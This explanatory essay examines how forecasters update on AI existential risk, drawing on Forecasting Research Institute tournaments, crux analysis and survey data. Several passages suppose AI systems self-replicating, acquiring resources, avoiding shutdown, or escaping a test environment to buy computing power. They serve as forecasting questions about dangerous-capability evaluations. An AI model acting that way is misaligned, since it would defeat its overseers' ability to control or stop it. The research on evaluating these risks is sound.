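A forecaster can be overconfident because she has not accounted for evidence she expects to see. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes people who became much more worried after trying a new AI system such as GPT-4. That makes sense if the system surprised them, but if they had expected it to be that good, they should have been worried already.

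This follows from the martingale property, the rule that a person's probability now must equal the average she expects to have later. Carlsmith points out that the rule does not prevent her from predicting the direction of her next update. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, you have a 10% chance of dying, so your overall risk is 8%. A mile before the waterfall you will learn whether it exists. You therefore have an 80% chance of becoming more worried, but only by two points, and a 20% chance of becoming less worried by eight points. The two possibilities balance:

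0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

Some people who think AI will probably be safe are in a similar position. If they expect very powerful AI and think it carries a small risk, they may become slightly more worried as it approaches and less worried once it has arrived safely.

The rule does limit the chance they can give to becoming much more worried. If a person's estimate is p now and she gives a chance c to it later reaching x times p, those cases alone contribute c × x × p to the average of her possible future estimates. This can't exceed p, so c can't exceed 1/x. The median skeptic of 2023, at 0.1%, should have given no more than a 1% chance to ever reaching 10%. The rule restricts the median concerned participant much less. At 25%, she could consistently assign a chance as high as about 76% to her estimate later falling to 1%.

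Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with someone who gives GPT-6, then hypothetical, an 80% chance of being "scary smart" and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it were. To be consistent, she must give catastrophe at least a 40% chance now, since 0.8 × 50% = 40%. If she says 10%, she is underestimating either how capable she expects the system to be or how much it will worry her.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. His numbers implied a risk of about 8% if those systems did arrive. But he expected to be more worried than that if he ever faced machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

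Forecasters who expect to react more strongly later have a reason to update now only if the later reaction would be more accurate. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is afraid of flying and knows she will overestimate the risk of a crash once she is on the plane. She should not raise her estimate in advance. He also warns against keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency. If an earlier estimate was too low, the forecaster should correct it, even if no new evidence explains the size of the change.

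### Testing whether beliefs move too much

A single change of mind rarely shows whether someone has broken the rule, because she may have received surprising evidence. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the rule into a statistical test that compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much her uncertainty falls. The movement in one update is the square of the change in her probability. Her uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

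Let p₀ be her probability before some evidence, p₁ her probability afterwards, and E an average weighted by her own probabilities. Because E[p₁] = p₀:

expected movement = E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

expected fall in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀²

Expected movement always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the waterfall example, the expected movement is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08², or 0.0016, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.0736 to an average of 0.072. The equality holds for any number of updates if the movements are added together.

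A forecaster can therefore expect only a limited amount of movement. At 25%, her uncertainty is 0.1875, and it can't fall below zero, so her expected movement can't exceed 0.1875 even if she follows the question forever. Each swing from 25% to 50%, or back again, adds 0.0625, so three swings add up to 0.1875. She could make more by chance, but she should have put the probability of making 30 at no more than 10%.

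A steady climb can also produce excess movement. A forecaster who goes from 10% to 50% in four equal steps has a total movement of 0.04, while her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25. One such climb may reflect surprising news, but many unrelated climbs would suggest that forecasters had been slow to account for evidence they could have expected.

The test can detect correlation neglect once the answer is known. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and moves to 97% or 3%, depending on which way a finding points, when the finding justifies only 67% or 33%. Her first move passes the test, because any single move from 50% produces as much movement as reduction in uncertainty. But she is wrong a third of the time, and learning the answer then moves her from 97% to 0% or from 3% to 100%. Her total movement averages 0.53, more than twice the 0.25 by which her uncertainty falls. Someone who first moved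 only to 55% or 45% would average 0.24, slightly less than the fall in uncertainty.

Excess movement shows that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but the cause could be either poor updating or a poor prior. The equality uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so a person with a badly mistaken prior can fail the test even if she updates perfectly. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and learns that he was wrong has a movement of almost 1, although his initial uncertainty was only 0.001. Testing many forecasters helps only if they are reacting to different evidence, because a thousand people who all became more worried after the same AI release may provide little more information than one.

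## What happened when AI risk forecasters argued for weeks?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with opposing views on AI argue at length, and both times their forecasts changed very little. The first time was a tournament in 2022. The second was a much smaller project in 2023, in which the two sides' median estimates started at 0.10% and 25%.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's research director argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that public debate about such threats often relies on unstated forecasts, which he wanted to put on record.

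The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier short-range tournaments, and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table shows answers from 88 superforecasters.

Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for good written explanations. Superforecasters and experts began exchanging arguments only after months of work on the questions. On AI, the teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive in time and whether those systems would have any way to kill everyone. Some forecasters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that it might use engineered diseases or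 technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

In the table of median forecasts below, extinction means a human population under 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 5.3 |
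| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 3.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 | 1.8 |

Over longer periods, the groups' forecasts differed more in percentage points but less in log-odds, so their relative disagreement was greatest about the years just ahead. Their forecasts of extinction by 2100 differed eightfold, compared with the 250-fold difference in 2023, when the institute deliberately recruited people from opposite ends of the debate.

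Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the eightfold difference. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that, by 2070, cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labor completely or would transform the economy just as profoundly. With this assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who responded and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption. Fewer than 25 AI experts answered, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

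The groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. After the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They consider this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views on questions where they had little risk of embarrassing feedback.

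But Bayesians who differ on how far to trust theoretical arguments can also exchange them for four months and stay where they are.

Karger and colleagues have some evidence for their explanation. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. The extreme forecasts could come from a belief that the danger is decades away, but the overestimates are harder to justify. Someone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too, but less reason after months of hearing them disagree.

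### Scoring people on what others think

The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave her own forecast and predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. She scored higher if her predictions were closer to what they actually forecast.

Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this test are also good at short-range forecasting, but it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts many decades ahead.

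Superforecasters scored better than experts, and in both groups people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24%, less than three times as high, among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people).

The superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, which is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have done better because they know each other's habits.

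The link between high scores and low estimates could also arise if people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts extinction at 40% would then predict everyone else badly, whether or not 40% is a good estimate. But this wouldn't explain why the best scorers in both groups gave estimates below even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on short-range questions.

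### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Some readers thought the participants had not argued enough. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Damien Laird, who took part, recalled that comments and messages declined as the tournament went on. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

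The 2023 project was partly a response to these complaints. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to forecast above 10%. They found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where many people consider AI risk a priority.

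For eight weeks in April and May, the two groups debated on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk in advance, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

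Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it is unclear which way they moved as a group. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

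The skeptics also disagreed widely among themselves. Their highest initial estimate was 30 million times their lowest, a gap of 17 in log-odds, or about three times the gap between the two groups' medians. The gap between the highest and lowest initial estimates in the concerned group was 3.8. By the end, the most worried skeptic, at 2%, was close to the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%.

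Differences among extremely small probabilities may not reflect carefully held beliefs. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but even a small fraction of that effect would matter for an estimate like 0.0001%.

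### Why some of them moved

Much of the change in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public had responded. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because greater public awareness seemed to make a slowdown or halt in AI research more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which they had not really factored into their original estimate.

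Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI systems taking control without causing such a catastrophe. The third gave no explanation. So at most about half of the people who moved toward the skeptics did so because of something the skeptics told them.

The skeptics saw the same news about GPT-4 and regulation. Rosenberg and colleagues list how well society will respond to the dangers of AI among the groups' main disagreements. When governments began to act, someone who had expected them to do nothing would be reassured, while someone who had always expected them to act would learn little. The two groups could therefore have moved closer because they interpreted outside events differently, even if neither had persuaded the other.

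### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants wrote down what they considered the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' main arguments were that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the skeptics' side. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned group worried about the speed of progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and commercial pressure to be careless.

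The arguments each group gave did not fully match those the other group attributed to it. Rosenberg and colleagues list the claim that 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous among the skeptics' arguments, but not among those the concerned group attributed to them. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was the need for caution about extreme dangers, however unlikely. Because that argument is about what to do, a person can accept it without raising the probability she assigns to those dangers.

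Seven skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach. Still, the participants seem to have exchanged their main arguments successfully, so it is unlikely that the gap came mostly from arguments one side had never heard.

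### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more closely about a longer period and a wider range of harms. A survey prompted by a participant's suggestion asked about the chance of at least one of three outcomes in the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, or a fall in human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%, a gap of only 0.4 in log-odds.

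The survey changed both the period and the list of harms, so we can't tell which change brought the groups' forecasts closer together. Answers to another question suggest that counting more kinds of disaster would not have been enough by itself. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

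Timing seems to be a large part of the disagreement. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future and to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median was 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

Yet the skeptics and the concerned group gave nearly the same chance (90% and 88%) that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many tasks would still require people. They expected a long delay between AI becoming very capable and AI becoming very powerful, while the concerned group expected almost none.

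If the skeptics had spread their 30% probability of harm evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100, but their median probability of an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%. They must have expected the early decades to be safer than average, or most of the harms to fall short of an existential catastrophe, or both. Many still considered the danger worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance.

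These answers give reason to doubt that the skeptics simply considered AI harmless. They are much weaker evidence about the year 3000, because most research on human forecasting covers periods of two years or less.

### Selection and small numbers

Rosenberg and colleagues kept the project small so that participants could engage deeply with one another. But this meant that each median was the sixth-highest of 11 answers. The skeptics' median could have risen from 0.10% to 0.12% because one or two of them changed their minds.

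The researchers also selected people who disagreed, so the project can't show how far apart AI experts and forecasters usually are. The tournament is a better guide, although its experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The selection could also have made persuasion look harder than it is. The skeptics had all given a probability below 1% in a tournament with months of debate, so the project left out anyone whom the arguments had already convinced. The effect is probably small, because the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and most would have qualified. Still, the project tested whether more discussion changes the minds of people who had already resisted a good deal of it.

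Scholars who collaborate with their opponents rarely give up their positions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of such scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. In the AI project, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates for reasons other than fixing a typing error. Revising an estimate is not the same as reporting a change of belief, but the AI forecasters don't appear unusually stubborn.

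### An hour's argument in front of newcomers

People new to the subject change their views more easily. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

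Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, taken from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The results below group them by how much they said they had known about the arguments beforehand, leaving out one person who had known nothing:

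| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the hour-long talk, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with their estimates. After they had all heard the same evidence, those more familiar with the subject tended to give lower estimates than newcomers.

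Bayesian updating can produce this pattern even if everyone agrees on what the arguments mean. The experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before, so hearing them again should have changed their forecasts very little. Kestin and Soares suggest instead that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing understand human values better. But only two experts changed their forecasts at all, so the downward shift could easily be due to chance.

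The upward shift among newcomers is clearer, although it does not show that they became more accurate. They had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is an author of the study. They knew which side he would take, so by the martingale property they should not have expected the talk to raise their estimates on average. But the talk may have been better than they expected, and since they all heard the same one, that surprise could have raised everyone's estimates together.

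Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares found that people whose probabilities rose more also tended to gain more confidence, and they take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. We would also expect this pattern if listeners overestimated how much they could learn from an hour's talk.

The contrast with the skeptics of 2023 is partly due to their different starting probabilities. A newcomer who goes from 50% to 62% multiplies her odds by about 1.6. A skeptic at 0.10% who found the talk equally strong evidence would go to 0.16%. That is a larger change than the median skeptic made in eight weeks, but it would not show up in the Harvard survey because its lowest range was "under 5%".

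## Which evidence would close the gap, and has any arrived since?

Besides debating, participants in the 2023 project had to look for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would shift a forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Almost all of the answers were due by 2030. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that they answered in about an hour.

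For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, since the two probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the participant's current one.

### How much a forecaster expects to learn

An event that would terrify a forecaster is a poor crux if she is sure it won't happen. The institute's measure, value of information, therefore weights each change of belief by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. If C is the crux and U is a catastrophe by 2100:

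D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a forecaster is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and she has moved from p to q, D is how much better she now expects to score with q than with p.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The yes is worth 0.123 and the no is worth 0.006, so the value of the question is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 to her, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as certainty.

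That is roughly what the project achieved. As a share of the crystal ball's value, the median value of a participant's own best question is 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. The skeptics' percentage is higher, but it is a share of a much smaller total, because someone at 0.1% is already nearly sure of the answer. Even the crystal ball is worth only 0.008 to that person, about a seventieth of what it is worth to someone at 25%.

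The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their probability of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put it at 5% or higher. The median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) said they had halved their estimates. The same announcement would not change the median skeptic's estimate.

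Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't identify what the evidence would be. If every superforecaster waited for the others to become worried, the group could be slow to react to evidence that each member would have found convincing alone.

Several much-discussed possible developments had no informational value for the median person in either group, including American economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release. An AI solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Collatz conjecture, also had no informational value for the median skeptic. The median skeptic gave such a solution a 20% chance of happening by 2030, compared with 10% from the median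 concerned participant.

Both groups already expected very capable AI by 2100 and disagreed about what would follow, so even dramatic progress in AI can leave their disagreement about risk almost unchanged.

### Cruxes that bring people together or push them apart

A question can teach two people a great deal without bringing them any closer. The institute's second measure, value of discrimination, is the amount by which a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between a particular skeptic and a particular concerned participant. It adds up the divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to:

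disagreement = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

The measure of disagreement multiplies the gap between two people's probabilities by the gap between their log-odds, so it reflects both scales. The value of discrimination is their disagreement now minus their average disagreement after the crux resolves. Calculating that average requires a single probability for the crux, so the institute uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

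A crux is convergent if this value is positive and divergent if it is negative. The ideal convergent crux is an event that two people interpret in the same way but give very different probabilities. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because she gives that growth a 1% chance and he gives it 44%. Waiting until 2030 would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

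No real question came close to closing the gap. The best asked whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this question was expected to narrow the disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven pairs.

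The researchers ranked all 121 pairs by how much the question would reduce each pair's disagreement and took the middle pair as typical. They call the skeptic in that pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe, now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
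| Gap in log-odds | | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of a yes at 22%. When the two outcomes are weighted accordingly, their disagreement falls by 5.35% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get 21.5 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7. Either way, the project's best question was expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

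If the question resolved yes, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because she would become much more worried and he would hardly react. They would converge only if evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried. How much convergence to expect depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael should expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points, because of the martingale property (her expected future forecast equals her current one). Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely, should expect it to shrink to 20.9.

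Measured by the two groups' medians, however, a yes would cut the gap in log-odds from 5.8 to 3.5, with the median skeptic at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks of debate had cut it only to 5.3. But the median skeptic gave a yes, the result that would move skeptics most, only a 1% chance.

Another convergent question was whether the computing power needed for leading performance in a major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Nearly everyone agreed that such a fall would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI was improving itself. If it didn't happen, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23%.

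The most divergent question was whether the five alignment researchers would become less worried. For the pair in the middle of that ranking, the concerned participant started at 30% and would move to 15% after a yes or 33.8% after a no. The skeptic would stay at 0.0000001% either way. He gave the researchers a 1% chance of becoming less worried, compared with her 20%. Their combined probabilities therefore favor a no, which would make her more worried and increase the pair's disagreement by about 10% on average.

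Explosive growth was the ideal crux for Alice and Bob, but the real participants would update on it in different directions. A later version of the question asked whether world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic gave it 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Within the concerned group, six would become less worried and five more worried. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

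### How far to trust these numbers

Participants were guessing how they would react to events that most of them had considered for only ten minutes. One question asked about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant expected to raise their forecast to 37% if this happened. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, which was below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

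People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

The rankings are also uncertain, because each group had only 11 people. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The top few questions usually stayed near the top, but many others changed places.

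The researchers asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how much disagreement resolving several would remove. If resolving each of ten cruxes removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, resolving all ten would remove about 40%. But real cruxes overlap. An AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is also more likely to be able to write better AI software, so a second alarming result would often add less than the first.

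### Why both sides can expect vindication

Like Blake, who expects evidence to bring Yael toward him, people who agree on the likelihoods expect evidence to move others toward their own prior. Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in 2021 that such people expect better evidence to move others further in that direction. One source of evidence is better than another, in this sense, if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. For quantities with many possible values, the theorem also requires a similar ordering of the two priors.

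For a yes-or-no claim, a short calculation shows how far. Let my prior be a and yours be b. The average I expect for your posterior is:

b + (a − b) × (share of your uncertainty that you expect the evidence to remove)

Uncertainty is again p(1 − p). If you expect a test to remove a quarter of your uncertainty, I expect it to move your probability a quarter of the way from your prior to mine.

The table applies this to the median skeptic, at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant, at 25%. The first row is the imperfect test discussed earlier, and the other two are better tests. The first column gives the chance of an alarming result if a catastrophe is coming, and the second gives the chance if it is not.

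| Alarming if catastrophe is coming | Alarming if not | Where he expects her to end up | Where she expects him to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% | 25% |

With a perfect test, each expects the other's posterior to average exactly their own prior, because they agree on what each result would mean but disagree on how likely each result is. He gives an alarming result a 0.1% chance, so he is almost certain that her estimate will drop to zero. She gives it a 25% chance, so she thinks there is a 25% chance that his will jump to 100%.

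Both sides could therefore be equally keen to fund the same test, each expecting the result to count against the other. Wanting more research doesn't mean that someone secretly doubts their position, and it doesn't show which side is right.

Using the 2023 forecasts, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the skeptics would learn from each crux, replacing the skeptics' probabilities of a yes with the concerned group's. This made the median value of information about 120 times higher on the question about dangerous capabilities. The concerned group thought a yes, which would surprise the skeptics, was much more likely than the skeptics did. The researchers point out that the two groups could bet on a difference like this.

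The theorem is less reassuring for AI than it looks, because it requires forecasters to agree on how probable the evidence is under each outcome. Blake's answers imply that a yes is 1.1 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, while Yael's imply a ratio of 1.5. Both therefore treat a yes as evidence that a catastrophe is coming. On explosive growth, many participants disagreed even about which way the evidence pointed, and in that case neither side can count on new evidence to bring the other closer.

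### What would count as a yes?

Whether the best crux has resolved depends on its wording, which is strict in some ways and lenient in others. A yes requires credible evidence that an evaluation project has established all three abilities in leading models, by testing them in the real world or in a close simulation. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment and bought itself computing power would be alarming, but it would not meet the third condition if its developer then switched it off without difficulty.

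The first condition requires only detailed, workable plans for self-replication, so a model wouldn't have to copy itself to meet it. The evaluators also set their own standards for what counts as effective. If several projects reached different conclusions, a panel of experts would try to determine the majority view. Two forecasters could therefore read the same evaluation in 2026 and disagree about whether it had settled the question, and the formulas don't account for such disagreement.

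Participants could still interpret a clear yes differently. One skeptic pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities, that a yes wouldn't require it to harm anyone, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve safeguards. Two concerned participants would also have been somewhat reassured, one because evaluators had been good enough to catch the behavior. Another concerned participant would have added ten points to his estimate because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner than he had thought.

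Forecasters can avoid some of this by writing down in advance how they would react to partial results, such as two abilities out of three, or all three in a simulation that critics consider unrealistic. Otherwise, each can decide afterwards that the result was roughly what they expected.

### What the tournament's first results show

More direct evidence has come from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts also made short-range forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI progress. Three were about language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical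 Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
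| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups had expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. They had predicted Olympiad gold for 2035 and the experts for 2030.

If each group were a single forecaster, each row would be evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, and the last column would give its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would take someone undecided between the two views to 98% confidence in the experts' view. But all four results came from the same advances in language models, so multiplying the ratios counts much of the evidence more than once. If the four amounted to a single result with a typical ratio of 2.8, the same person would only reach 74%, so the right figure is somewhere between 74% and 98%.

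Across all the resolved questions, however, the experts had no such advantage. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts had also expected faster change in climate technology, but they were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

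The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so a mistake about hydrogen is weak evidence about an AI researcher's judgment. It does suggest that specialists may overpredict progress in their own field, a bias that happened to make the AI experts' forecasts more accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, so their success is not clear support for the skeptics, who tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Ten independent events that each have a 3% chance will all fail to happen 74% of the time, and someone who gave each almost no chance would then outscore someone who had correctly given each 3%. A short record without disasters is therefore not enough to tell whether a very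 low probability was too low.

### Does accuracy predict views on risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate short-range forecasters had instead given consistently higher or lower estimates of AI catastrophe, that would have been a reason for others to move toward those estimates.

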